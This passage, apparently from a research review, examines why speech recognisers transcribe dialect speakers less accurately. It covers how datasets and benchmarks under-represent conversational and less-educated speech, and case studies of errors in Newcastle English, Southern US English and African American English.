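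The team also struggled to get strangers to talk. Broad prompts such as "talk about politics" produced hesitant, superficial answers, so the team had journalists help write specific questions. When people in Madurai were asked about a local landmark, nearly everyone described the same temple, and the team had to add hints to get other answers. Conversations between two people make up 17% of the recordings. The team wanted at least 25%, but strangers who met for the task often had little to say to each other.

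### Words without an agreed spelling

A transcriber who hears a dialect word may have no standard way to write it. Javed and colleagues produced two transcripts because spoken and written forms differ so much in Indian languages. Transcribers first wrote down the sounds they heard. Specialists then replaced these with textbook forms, following rules the team and linguists had written for each of the 22 languages. Publishing both versions lets developers choose between them, but producing the second adds another stage of work.

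To build CORAA, Candido Junior and colleagues combined four older collections of Brazilian speech whose transcribers had followed different rules. Many speakers shorten "cantando" ("singing") to something like "cantano", for example. One project's transcripts marked this pronunciation, while another's kept the normal spelling, so a recogniser trained on both would be given two spellings for the same sounds. The team standardised some of the differences and told their annotators to keep common spoken forms, such as "tá" for "está" ("is") and "cê" for "você" ("you").

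The Gram Vaani recordings give a rough idea of how much everyday vocabulary can differ from a standard word list. Bhanushali and colleagues started with a Hindi pronunciation dictionary of 30,198 words, and their transcripts contained 19,435 words that were not in it. Some of these were transcribers' mistakes, and others were presumably names, English words and regional forms, but the paper doesn't give a breakdown.

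The spelling problem is well documented. It probably also discourages dataset builders from recording dialects, although none of these teams gives it as a reason for leaving one out.

### Subtitles that tidy up speech

Transcripts can leave out dialect that is present in the audio. If someone says "we was sat there ages" and the subtitle reads "We sat there for ages", training on this pair rewards the recogniser for leaving out "was" and adding "for". The recording still counts towards the dataset's hours of informal speech. With enough pairs like this, a recogniser may learn to convert dialect into standard English but not to transcribe it word for word.

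Earlier examples showed editors tidying parliamentary speeches and subtitlers shortening television dialogue. Candido Junior and colleagues were wary of subtitles, so after downloading them for 908 TEDx talks in Portuguese, they had annotators listen to each excerpt and correct the text where necessary. Whisper's 680,000 hours of training data are too much to check this way. We can therefore only guess how often the transcripts tidy up dialect, though it would be surprising if this were rare.

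### What quality checks discard

Most dataset builders remove recordings that don't match their transcripts. They often use a speech model to score how well each sentence fits its audio, then drop sentences beyond a cut-off. Bhanushali and colleagues applied such a cut-off to about 116 hours of transcribed messages and kept about 100. Their transcripts came from crowd workers and contained errors, so some filter was reasonable.

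The risk is that a model unfamiliar with a dialect will give low scores to dialect recordings whose transcripts are correct. Here is an example with invented numbers. Dialect makes up 10% of a collection, and the filter removes 40% of the dialect recordings and 10% of the rest. What remains is 6 parts dialect to 81 parts standard speech:

dialect share after filtering = 6 / (6 + 81) ≈ 6.9%

The filter has removed 13% of the audio, about the same proportion as in Gram Vaani, and cut the share of dialect by almost a third. The Gram Vaani team did not report which speakers its filter removed, so the effect on dialect there is unknown.

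Human checkers can have a similar effect, and the evidence for this is better. CORAA's 63 annotators judged whether each recording was usable and matched its text. Their agreement was modest, at 0.31 to 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Candido Junior and colleagues give several reasons, including that annotators from different parts of Brazil understood more or less of a recording depending on its accent. In the first months, the researchers discarded recordings on which the annotators disagreed. Speech in a less familiar accent was therefore probably more likely to be discarded, though the researchers did not count the losses by accent.

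Other rules removed typical features of conversation directly. The annotators rejected recordings with broken-off words or too much overlapping talk, and in one of the two checking tasks they also rejected recordings with swearing. Gram Vaani's team left out messages that had very poor sound, contained objectionable content or were "inarticulate", a word they don't define. If it means a bad line or mumbling, the rule did little harm, but if it covers people who had trouble putting a message together, the rule may have removed some of the least educated callers.

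### Other reasons for using scripts

Besides lowering costs, scripts let builders control what a dataset contains. In CETUC, every speaker reads the same phonetically balanced sentences, which cover the sounds of the language in suitable proportions. Even IndicVoices, which focuses on spontaneous speech, has 9% read speech. Javed and colleagues included it to get specialised words that people rarely use in unscripted speech.

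Scripts also protect privacy, because people chatting about their week may name relatives or mention an illness, while someone reading a sentence from Wikipedia reveals little except their voice. Asking for consent beforehand makes speech less natural, since people talk more carefully when they know that someone is recording them. One of CORAA's source projects, ALIP, recorded 11 conversations secretly and asked for permission afterwards. This may well have produced very natural speech, but few dataset builders could or should do it with thousands of people. Checking who is speaking can also be difficult. Javed and colleagues asked participants for a short video to confirm their age and gender, but some women were reluctant to make one, so the team offered them a live call with a female member of staff instead.

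Legal terms also matter. Anyone can use Common Voice for any purpose, and LibriVox recordings are in the public domain. ALIP and NURC-Recife, two of CORAA's sources, were available only for academic use. A company looking for training data would naturally start with Common Voice and LibriVox.

### Collections that began with everyday speech

IndicVoices set quotas for gender, age, location and educational background. When a group was short of speakers, the team asked local partners, including universities and charities, to find more. Coordinators helped people install the recording app at a local centre or at home. Participants spent one to four hours on tasks such as describing their daily routine or bargaining in an imaginary shop. They chose their own words, though role-play is not quite natural conversation. The test sets also include people with different levels of education, but the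 paper gives only average error rates for each language, so it does not show whether the recognisers did worse with less educated speakers.

Gram Vaani's recordings come from Mobile Vaani, a telephone service rather than a dataset project, which lets people in rural areas share news, ask about farming, complain about welfare payments or sing. It works on the most basic phones without an internet connection. A caller rings a local number, the system hangs up and calls back so that the call is free, and the caller then presses keys to listen or leave a message. Nobody has to read anything, which makes the service one of the few sources likely to include many people with little schooling. However, the published data has no education labels, and the only dialect labels listed are "Bihari", "Bhojpuri" and "unknown".

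The Vaani project collects speech in India by district instead of by language, because its organisers reason that language there changes gradually every few kilometres and a list of languages would miss much of the variation. They have recorded about 156,000 people and aim for about a million, with a range of educational backgrounds. In Bihar, speakers used 20 languages by the project's count, but 79% of the 5,013 hours recorded there are labelled Hindi, against 4% for Bhojpuri and 2% for Magahi. Some speakers may have used a local variety that they call Hindi. Speakers choose which language to use, though, and others may have chosen Hindi because it seemed more suitable for a recording, so collecting by district does not guarantee recordings of how people talk at home.

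CORAA has 291 hours of Brazilian speech, at least 65% of it spontaneous, but its sources differ greatly in whom they recorded. NURC-Recife, the largest source before processing, includes only speakers with higher education because the project set out to document educated urban speech. A dataset of mostly spontaneous speech can therefore still contain few people who left school early. SP2010, another source, recruited equal numbers of people with elementary schooling at most and people with higher education, balanced by age and sex. It would be a good dataset for comparing WER between education levels, which the Spanish PRESEEA interviews also allow, but with 30 speakers at each level it is enough to detect only a large difference.

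### Benchmarks made from the same material

The benchmarks developers use to compare recognisers often come from the same collections as the training data. All seven Hindi benchmarks in *Vistaar* belong to collections that also supply training recordings, and six consist of read speech. On those six, Google's recogniser and a research model called IndicWav2Vec had nearly the same average WER, 17.9% and 17.5%. On the seventh, Gram Vaani, they scored 59.9% and 42.1%. A developer who relied on the first six would have seen no reason to prefer either one for rural callers.

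Benchmarks also influence what developers work on. Bhogale and colleagues cite earlier research in which adjusting a language model to each benchmark's practice data cut WER by more than 6.5 points on average across eight languages. If the test is read speech, a developer can rank higher by matching its style without getting any better at transcribing conversation. This probably weakens the incentive to pay for conversational training data, though none of these papers measures how developers spend their budgets.

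Hugging Face runs the Open ASR Leaderboard, on which Srivastav and colleagues compare 86 systems. In May 2026, it announced 11 private English test sets for the leaderboard in *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*. Keeping the recordings private prevents developers from training on them, and the site hides the scores for individual sets, which makes it harder to tune a system to one of them. The sets contain about 19 hours of conversation and 10 hours of read speech in American, British, Indian, Australian and Canadian accents, but the Australian and Canadian recordings are all read. The announcement describes speakers only by country and gender, so the sets can't be used to measure whether education or regional dialect affects accuracy.

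They also have no effect on the default ranking, which still uses only the public datasets. Visitors can switch the private sets on. Hugging Face left them out by default partly because the two companies that supplied them, Appen and DataoceanAI, also sell training data, so a developer who had bought similar recordings might have an advantage. In a comment on the announcement, the researcher Wei Chu argued that the leaderboard was missing good open datasets "simply because their creators don't have sales teams". One of the organisers replied that anyone can propose a dataset.

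*Position: AI Leaderboards Are Underserving the Global South* (2026) argues more broadly that good regional benchmarks already exist, but the owners of global leaderboards ignore them because nothing obliges them to include them, while paying customers in richer countries can get problems fixed. The argument is stronger for languages than for ways of speaking. One of the benchmarks it lists, IndicSUPERB, is the source of *Vistaar*'s Kathbath recordings, in which people read sentences from Wikipedia and the news. Adding IndicSUPERB to a global leaderboard would therefore bring in more Indian languages but no conversational speech.

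The leaderboard's range has widened since May. *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) announced two more varieties of English in November. In December the leaderboard added 300 workplace clips, which test whether recognisers get details such as phone numbers and file paths right (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026, *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*). These clips are useful to businesses but have little to do with dialect.

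*The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*, by Bezzam, Banga and colleagues, introduces the addition most relevant to education, a pair of test sets in Hindi and Indian English called Monsoon. Voice Arena, the organisation behind Monsoon, describes the speech as spontaneous rather than read. Nine of the announcement's ten authors also worked on Voice of India, so the same commercial interest in regional recordings may apply. Monsoon has 4,888 speakers from hundreds of districts, and its labels include education and occupation. The announcement compares regions as an example, and finds that systems with almost the same overall score can differ substantially from one region to another. The same comparison should be feasible for education, because even if only one speaker in ten had left school early, there would be nearly 500 of them across the two languages.

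## Which features of dialect do recognisers get wrong?

Linguists compare a recogniser's transcript with the recording and try to trace each wrong word to a feature of the speaker's dialect. The studies below show how dialect leads to errors, but none compares speakers by education level. The link to schooling depends on who speaks the dialect.

### Sorting the errors in Newcastle

The most detailed work of this kind is on Geordie, the dialect of Newcastle in north-east England. Serditova, Tang and Steffens (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition Biases in Newcastle English*, sorted 1,076 errors from 32 speakers by their probable cause. Serditova and Tang (2026), in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, expanded this to 3,005 errors from 83 speakers. The recordings are spontaneous speech. The researchers used Rev AI, a commercial recogniser,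 because it did best of the four they tried, but its WER was still about 32% on the full collection of 160 speakers.

| Type of error | Share | Speaker said | Rev AI wrote | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | 60.8% | "fail" | "feel" | The local vowel in "fail" is close to the standard vowel in "feel" |
| Vocabulary | 19.6% | "nowt" ("nothing") | "now" | "Nowt" is rare in writing, and "now" is a common word that sounds similar |
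| Standardisation | 9.8% | "me life" | "my life" | The standard form is far more common in writing |
| Grammar | 7.8% | "me own" | "New Orleans" | "Me own" is rare in writing, and "New Orleans" sounds a little like it |

The remaining 2% were American spellings and missing plural endings. Rev AI does not publish its model or training data, so the causes are inferences from how the words sound.

Vowels caused over 60% of the pronunciation errors. For example, some Newcastle speakers pronounce "like" with a vowel close to the one in standard "lake", and Rev AI wrote "lake". Another 23% came mostly from p, t and k in the middle of a word, which local speakers pronounce with the throat partly closed, making the consonant less distinct. Rev AI transcribed "skipping" as "skiing" and "Satan" as "saying".

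To test this explanation for vowels, Serditova and Tang measured 1,857 examples of the vowels in words like "face" and "goat" from 12 speakers. In the standard accent of southern England, these vowels change in quality as the speaker says them, but in Newcastle they often stay steady or change in a different way. A woman with only one recognition error on these vowels pronounced them much as a southerner would, while a man with 15 and a woman with 12 used the local versions. The match wasn't perfect, since two other women had fairly similar vowels but different numbers of errors, five and one.

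Not all of the vocabulary errors involve dialect words. Excluding place names, "aye" ("yes") accounted for 38% of the errors, and "bairn" and "owt" ("anything") are also regional. But "bloke" and "telly" are colloquial all over Britain, and "A-levels" is the ordinary name of a school exam. Place names, such as Sunderland and Gateshead, made up 13% of all the vocabulary errors. Recognisers also get names wrong for speakers of the standard variety. Harrington and Hughes studied 99 southern English graduates, 91 of whom said the surname "Weasley", and Amazon's recogniser never got it right for 20 of them.

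The share for grammar is probably too low because of how the researchers defined grammar errors. They counted a standardisation error if the recogniser changed a dialect form but kept the meaning, such as transcribing "wor" ("our") as "our". They counted a grammar error only if the meaning was lost, such as transcribing "wor" as "were". About 166 of the standardisation errors, more than half, involved pronouns. Moving these to grammar would raise its share from 7.8% to about 13%.

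One mistranscribed phrase can also have several causes. The recogniser transcribed "wor lass gans" (roughly "my girlfriend goes" or "my wife goes") as "we were asking". The phrase contains a local pronoun, noun and verb, and the researchers counted each as a separate error. They say counting the phrase once might better reflect how the recogniser processes it.

The percentages cover only errors that the researchers could link to a known dialect feature. The researchers left out errors caused by noise, overlapping speech or anything unclear, and they do not say how many they left out. At a WER of 32%, an hour of talk at 150 words a minute contains about 2,900 errors, nearly as many as they sorted from all 48 recordings. Unless they used only a short part of each recording, they must have left out most errors. Pronunciation caused 60.8% of the dialect errors they identified, but those pronunciation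 errors could be a much smaller share of all errors.

Socioeconomic status did not significantly predict the number of errors, but the groups were unequal in size, and two of them, "students" and "retired", are not social classes. Grammar errors made up 12% of the errors for working-class speakers and 7% for middle-class speakers. The researchers had data on each speaker's education but left it out of their statistical model. Adding it would be easy and useful.

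### Vowels in the southern United States

In *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025) compared people from eastern Tennessee, in southern Appalachia, with people from central Pennsylvania. Everyone read aloud the story of Goldilocks and another short text. The researchers ran the recordings through DARLA, a recogniser built for linguists, and looked only at vowels.

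DARLA misidentified more sounds for the Tennessee speakers. The researchers attributed 50.2% of the errors for this group to the Southern Vowel Shift, a set of linked changes in how people in the American South pronounce vowels. One of these changes makes "ride" sound more like "rahd".

Everyone read the same texts, so differences in grammar and vocabulary could not have caused the gap. The result also shows that an accent can cause errors even when people are reading. The 50.2% figure covers only vowel errors in one rather dated system, so it is not the share of all transcription errors that the accent would cause today.

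### Four ethnic groups in the Pacific Northwest

Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew (2022), in *Uneven success*, tested a transcription tool based on Microsoft's recogniser with speakers from four ethnic groups in the American Pacific Northwest. Wassink's slides for a talk on the same project, also titled *Uneven success* (2021), report 1.6 errors per 100 words for white speakers, 3.6 for African American speakers, 6.3 for speakers from the Yakama (a Native American people) and 6.6 for Mexican American speakers. There were only 16 speakers, three to six in each group.

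Wassink and colleagues looked for 18 pronunciation features and found that they accounted for 20% of the errors. One is a softened "ch", which led the recogniser to transcribe "cheat" as "sheet". Another is the merger of two vowels before "n", which makes "pen" sound like "pin", and the recogniser wrote "pin".

This figure is not directly comparable with the one from Newcastle, where pronunciation caused 60.8% of the errors counted, because the two are shares of different totals. Wassink and colleagues included errors unrelated to any particular dialect, such as "are" for "our" and "topless" for the town name Toppenish. Serditova and Tang left such errors out unless they could connect them to the local dialect.

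The slides also report that 70% of the errors came from conversation and the rest from word games and reading. But conversation also supplied at least three-quarters of the words, going by the slides' word counts, so its share of the errors doesn't show that it was harder for the recogniser.

A follow-up study, *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025), tested commercial services from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM as they were in 2022. It used four speakers from each of the four groups, and each person read words in the same frame, "write ___ today". The WERs were as follows.

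| Recogniser | White | African American | Mexican American | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

The researchers conclude that vowels are a main source of the gaps. For example, recognisers transcribed "caught" as "cot", which many Americans pronounce the same way. They also transcribed "next" as "neck", because speakers often drop the final t. The researchers checked a sample of the errors they had attributed to pronunciation, and the audio supported that explanation in about 85% of cases.

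But the three features with reported figures, the "caught" vowel, the "pen" vowel and dropped final consonants, occurred with too few errors to explain the gaps. For African American speakers, the three combined occurred with 13 of Apple's 1,854 errors, and the share was below 1% for every group and every recogniser. Other pronunciation differences may well account for many more errors, but the study doesn't show this. It also can't show that pronunciation matters more than grammar or vocabulary, because everyone read the same words. The sentence frame also makes the task unusually hard, since "write caught today" gives a recogniser no context for choosing between "caught" and "cot".

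### Common features and costly features

A feature can cause many errors because speakers use it constantly or because it usually leads to an error when they do:

errors from a feature = times used × extra errors each time

Suppose a speaker uses a local vowel 200 times in a conversation, and it causes an extra error one time in twenty. The vowel would add 10 errors. If the same speaker leaves out "is" or "are" 5 times, and each omission causes one extra error, the omissions would add 5. Pronunciation would then cause more errors in total, although each omission is 20 times as likely to cause an error as each use of the vowel.

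*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* measured the effect of one grammar feature and one pronunciation feature. It tested five freely available recognisers on 10,036 short stretches of speech by 223 African American speakers. The grammar feature was leaving out "is" or "are", as in "They almost alike". The pronunciation feature was dropping the second of two consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" becomes "tes'".

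In stretches of speech without word-final consonant pairs, WER was 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points higher when the speaker left out "is" or "are" than when they said it. In stretches with such pairs, the difference was 3.0 to 9.0 points. Dropping a final consonant made that word more likely to be wrong with all five recognisers, but it raised the WER of the whole stretch by at most about 3 points. For four of the five, this small increase disappeared in stricter tests that counted each stretch only once.

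Some of the grammar effect may come from recognisers adding the standard word. If a speaker says "They almost alike" and the output is "They are almost alike", the scoring program counts one insertion against three reference words, a WER of 33%, although the meaning is the same. The pronunciation effect may be too low, because dropped consonants are hard to identify and mistakes in identifying them tend to hide real differences. The researchers detected them with a program that agreed with one human annotator 64% of the time and with the other 41%. The two annotators agreed with each other only 60% of the time.

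The study also tested whether having both features in the same stretch of speech causes more errors than the sum of their separate effects. The effects added up, although the estimates are also consistent with a combined effect up to 4 points larger or 8 points smaller than the sum.

German results also suggest that a different word is more likely to cause an error than a different pronunciation or word form. According to *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025), Whisper large-v3 correctly transcribed 86% of words that were the same in the dialect and in standard German. It got 75% right when only the pronunciation or word form differed. When the dialect used a different word altogether, it got 63% wrong.

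Someone with a strong accent but standard grammar and vocabulary may get a much better transcript than someone who also uses dialect grammar and vocabulary. If people with less schooling use more dialect grammar and vocabulary, as seems likely in many places, these errors would affect them most. Tests on read speech would mostly miss these errors.

### Errors that don't sound like the speech

The recordings from Bradford and Leicester show the errors that result when a recogniser is biased towards standard sentences. Harrington and colleagues found 1,341 errors, of which 59% were substitutions. Just over two-thirds of the substitutions sounded at least partly like what the speaker had said. For example, the recogniser transcribed "Gurmukhi", the script used for writing Punjabi, as "good monkey".

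Many of the other substitutions involved non-standard grammar, broken-off words or another error nearby. The recogniser also added small words that made sentences more grammatical, as when it changed "for long time" to "for a long time". Similarly, recognisers replace Bengali dialect words with standard ones. Harrington and colleagues sorted errors by type of word and effect on meaning but did not count how many came from dialect, so their results can't confirm the Newcastle percentages.

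### Does a stronger dialect mean more errors?

Two people from the same street can differ greatly in how much dialect they use. Linguists measure this as dialect density, which is roughly the share of a speaker's words or sounds that carry dialect features. In Hung, Cardoso and colleagues, in *Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties*, the definition is

dialect density = accent features used / chances to use them

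A speaker who had 40 chances to use an accent feature and did so 30 times would score 0.75. The researchers then rescaled the scores to make them easier to compare.

Researchers tested Google's recogniser on ten men, two from each of five British varieties, who all gave the same scripted answers to 15 interview questions. Two phoneticians listened for 61 accent features in two of the answers. Because the script was the same, the scores reflect only pronunciation. The table gives each man's word error rate (WER) and his average sound length in milliseconds. Longer sounds mean slower speech.

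| Variety | WER | Average sound length |
|---|---|---|
| West Yorkshire | 9% and 10% | 72 and 72 |
| General Northern English | 11% and 18% | 71 and 63 |
| Received Pronunciation, the traditional prestige accent | 16% and 18% | 70 and 68 |
| Estuary English, from south-east England | 12% and 22% | 69 and 67 |
| Multicultural London English | 15% and 31% | 64 and 62 |

Speaking speed is a better guide to WER than dialect density. Across the ten men, WER and sound length correlate at about −0.78, so slower speakers tended to have lower WERs. The West Yorkshire speakers had the best transcripts even though their dialect density was among the highest, while the two men with the prestige accent had higher WERs despite low density.

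Hung and colleagues argue that the density of accent features still matters within a variety. For both Estuary English and Multicultural London English, the man who used more accent features had about twice the WER of the other. In each pair, he also spoke slightly faster, so speed may explain some of the difference. With only two men per variety, other differences between their voices could explain it too.

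Larger studies of African American English give better evidence that dialect density affects accuracy. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions* cites earlier work in which utterances with more dialect features had higher error rates. However, density measures count every feature equally. A speaker who drops many final consonants could have the same score as one who often leaves out "is" and "are", although the second speaker's transcript would probably be worse.

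### Can anyone predict the errors?

The same errors recurred in Newcastle, whereas mumbling would be expected to cause errors on all sorts of words, including many omissions. Rev AI wrote "say" for "see" 17 times, and changed "say" to "see" or "saying" to "seeing" 36 times. Two men in the first Newcastle study often used "aye", which was transcribed wrongly every time. Harrington and colleagues also describe earlier work in which most errors for West Yorkshire speakers were substitutions, while most errors for speakers of the standard variety were deletions.

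This makes random mumbling an unlikely explanation for many of the errors. However, in the Newcastle study, the researchers chose the dialect features in advance and kept only errors that matched them, so they were bound to find errors connected to those features. Judging how risky a feature is also requires knowing how often the recogniser handled it correctly.

Serditova and colleagues checked every use of "yous" (the plural of "you") and "wor" by all 160 speakers in the collection. The recogniser usually got "yous" wrong, and neither age nor gender made a significant difference, so the problem seems to be the word itself. It recognised "wor" more accurately for speakers aged 21 to 40 than for those aged 16 to 20.

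The comparison of African American speech with and without "is" or "are" is stronger evidence, because it includes stretches that the recognisers transcribed well and shows the same effect in five systems. Koenecke and colleagues' test of identical phrases suggests that pronunciation is another cause. Most of the other studies used only one recogniser, and several of the systems are now old or small, so the exact errors may differ in current products.

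Recognisers sometimes get even well-known problem words right. In the Bradford and Leicester recordings, the recogniser got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13. A list of dialect features can therefore show where errors are likely, but not which words the recogniser will get wrong in a particular recording.

Researchers could test this better by writing down the errors they expect before running the recogniser. For Newcastle, they could list words that sound like a different standard word in the local accent, such as "fail", which can sound like "feel", and count how often the predicted word appears in transcripts of new recordings. They could also play the same clips to listeners from Newcastle and from elsewhere, because someone unfamiliar with the accent might also hear "feel".

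## Are the speakers hard to understand, or are the models brittle?

Recurring dialect errors, like those in Newcastle, suggest that recognisers are brittle but don't prove it. The argument that the recogniser is at fault rests on three premises:

1. Listeners who know the variety understand it.
2. The recogniser gets words wrong from these speakers that it gets right from others.
3. Its errors fall once developers train it on that variety.

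If all three are true, the words are audible in the recording and the recogniser has had too little training on the variety. No single premise is enough to show this. A recogniser also gets ordinary words wrong when someone mumbles, and training it on mumbled speech would probably help. Unlike mumbling, a dialect is easy for some listeners to follow, so the argument depends most on the evidence about listeners. There is little of that evidence, because most tests of recognisers don't involve any listeners.

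Retraining has produced encouraging but mixed results. For example, Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a recogniser on Black speech, which narrowed the accuracy gap between Black and white tutors but did not close it.

### The same phrases from Black and white speakers

The best-known evidence that recognisers fail on words they can otherwise handle comes from a US study, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). It tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The Black speakers, all from CORAAL, lived in Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a small rural community in North Carolina. The white speakers came from Sacramento and rural Humboldt County in California.

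The researchers cut the interviews into clips of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. They then matched 2,141 clips from Black speakers with the same number from white speakers by age, gender and length, for a total of 19.8 hours of audio. Averaged over the five recognisers, WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser had the lowest WER for both groups, 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest average WER, 41%, compared with 30% for Black women.

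The average WER understates how often the transcripts were unusable. If a WER above 50% makes a transcript unusable, the transcripts were unusable for 23% of clips from Black speakers and 1.6% of clips from white speakers.

These products date from about 2019, so their error rates are out of date. The study is still useful because the researchers tried to find out which part of the recognisers was failing. They checked vocabulary first. Google's transcripts, taken together, contained 98.7% of the words that the Black speakers used and 98.6% of those that the white speakers used, so missing vocabulary could not explain the gap in error rates.

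Next they looked at language models. They could not access the ones inside the commercial products, so they used public models such as GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words at each point, so a lower figure means more predictable wording. GPT-2's average perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers and 55 for the white speakers, so the Black speakers' wording was easier to predict overall, perhaps because they used fewer different words. But some dialect grammar was much harder to predict. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, against 67 for "he's a pastor".

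Finally, the researchers found 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said. The WERs on these phrases were as follows.

| Recogniser | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

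Koenecke and colleagues describe the gap on these phrases as equally large. This is true in relative terms, because the average WER was about twice as high for Black speakers on both the phrases and the full clips. In percentage points, the gap was 16 on the full clips and about 10 on the phrases. That may be because short, common phrases are easier for everyone, or because some of the gap on the full clips comes from wording.

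### What the phrase test rules out

If two people say the same words and one gets a worse transcript, vocabulary and grammar cannot explain the difference. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the recognisers' acoustic models were mainly responsible, and that developers had probably trained them on too little speech from Black speakers.

The test is weaker evidence about the rest of the interviews. A phrase qualified only if a white Californian had also said it, which excludes most phrases with African American grammar. Later work suggests that such grammar causes errors. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* measures the effect of leaving out "is" or "are". It also describes an earlier study of the "habitual be", as in "she be working" (she usually works). Google's recogniser made more errors on this "be", and on the words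 around it, than on other uses of "be". For instance, it could transcribe "be comin'" as "became".

The phrase test also leaves several possible explanations for the gap on the matched phrases. The Black speakers may have pronounced the words differently, spoken faster or with a different rhythm, or had worse recordings. Only some of these would count as brittleness, since people can also struggle to understand very fast speech or poor audio.

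Recording quality is a concern because the Princeville interviews, which date from 2004, were recorded on cassette tape, while all the others were digital. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, ran a version of Whisper on the Princeville tapes and on 316 utterances by Black residents of Princeville in a professionally recorded documentary. WER was 56% on the tapes, 29% on the documentary, and 25% to 27% on digital recordings from two Georgia communities.

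On these figures, the tapes could account for about half of Princeville's errors. That estimate is probably too high, because the film shows different people, and film-makers tend to choose clear speakers and cut unclear moments. Princeville's wording is also unusual. Li and colleagues trained small language models on transcripts from each of the other CORAAL communities, and every model predicted Princeville's transcripts least accurately.

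Tape can't explain the result for Washington, though, because Koenecke and colleagues used digital recordings from 2016 for that city. The median WER there was still 31%, compared with 18% in Sacramento and 15% in Humboldt County. In Rochester it was only 20%.

The difference between Rochester and the other two Black communities fits how much dialect people used. A linguist measured dialect density, here the number of dialect features per word, in 150 clips. For example, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name" has 5 features in 13 words, or 0.38. The average density was 0.19 in Princeville, 0.088 in Washington and 0.047 in Rochester, the same order as their error rates. Dialect therefore looks like a better explanation than race itself, although three places are too few to be sure.

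The Black and white speakers also lived in different parts of the country, so some of the gap could be regional. Wassink and colleagues' study avoided this problem because all its speakers came from the Pacific Northwest. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) notes that white speakers again had the lowest error rates there, followed by African American speakers.

Human transcribers marked something as unintelligible in 16% of the CORAAL clips and 11% of the Californian ones. This suggests that the CORAAL recordings were slightly harder for people to understand too, unless the two teams of transcribers had different standards for marking a word as unintelligible. But leaving out the marked clips barely changed the results, so the unintelligible passages did not create the gap.

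CORAAL's transcribers were researchers familiar with African American English, and several of them worked on each transcript. They could write down nearly everything, which suggests that the speech is intelligible to people who know the variety. This argument is partly circular, however, because their transcript is also treated as the correct answer, and nobody can tell from the transcript alone where they misheard.

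Researchers can get around this by having other people transcribe the same interviews. Heuser and colleagues did this with commercial services, but much of the disagreement they found was about style rather than mishearing. They ordered transcripts from one company twice, the second time asking for transcribers who knew African American accents. Those two versions were more alike than any other pair. Familiarity with the accents may have made little difference, or the same people could have worked on both orders.

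### Court reporters in Philadelphia

A stricter test uses sentences whose wording the researchers already know. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested court reporters, who write the official record of trials, in this way. The study is the most serious evidence against the premise that listeners understand the dialect.

Nine native speakers of African American English, from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City, read out 83 sentences from real speech. The sentences covered 13 features of the dialect's grammar, separately and in combination. Twenty-seven Philadelphia court reporters, about a third of the city's official pool, heard each sentence twice at high volume. They then had ten seconds to finish writing it down and to paraphrase it in "classroom English". They said the sound was better than they were used to in court.

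The reporters' certificates require at least 95% accuracy. In a summary of the study for general readers, Jones and Kalbfeld report that the reporters got 82.9% of the words right but only 59.5% of the sentences. In 31% of cases, their errors changed who did something, what they did, or when or where it happened. The reporters paraphrased no more than a third of the sentences correctly. One turned "he a delivery man" into "he's Larry, man". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), another wrote "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred" for a sentence in which "been" meant the transfer had happened long ago.

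Court reporters transcribe speech for a living, and many of them said they heard similar voices in criminal court. If they often fail, a recogniser's errors on the same dialect are less surprising. But the test was much harder than listening to ordinary conversation. The reporters heard isolated sentences, with no story or earlier question to help them. The sentences were also packed with dialect grammar, whereas speakers in the clips that Koenecke and colleagues' linguist examined used about one feature of African American grammar every 94 words on average.

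It's also doubtful that the reporters know the variety. They are certified mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges, so they are in much the same position as a recogniser trained on the standard variety. Hearing a dialect at work doesn't necessarily teach someone its grammar. Jones and Kalbfeld think the Black reporters may not have known the dialect well either, since these reporters often made a point of saying they didn't talk like that themselves.

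Black court reporters did not do significantly better overall. Jones and Kalbfeld found weak evidence that these reporters coped better with the accents but still struggled with the grammar. The Philadelphia Inquirer, however, reported that they made fewer syntax mistakes and paraphrased better. Only about seven of the 27 reporters were Black, too few to settle the question.

The study would be more informative about recognisers if people from the speakers' own neighbourhoods had done the same task. A score of 97% from them would be evidence that the reporters' errors came from unfamiliarity, whereas a score of 85% would mean the sentences themselves were probably hard to make out. Jones and Kalbfeld's summary describes no such group.

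### How much depends on the listener

Listeners also make many errors transcribing standard speech when they are unfamiliar with it. In *A Study on Native American English Speech Recognition by Indian Listeners* (Singh, MV and colleagues, 2021), 500 Indian undergraduates each transcribed ten sentences that American speakers had read aloud, with an overall WER of about 22%. Few people would conclude from this that Americans are hard to understand when they read aloud, but it is easy to blame a dialect's speakers for an error rate of that size.

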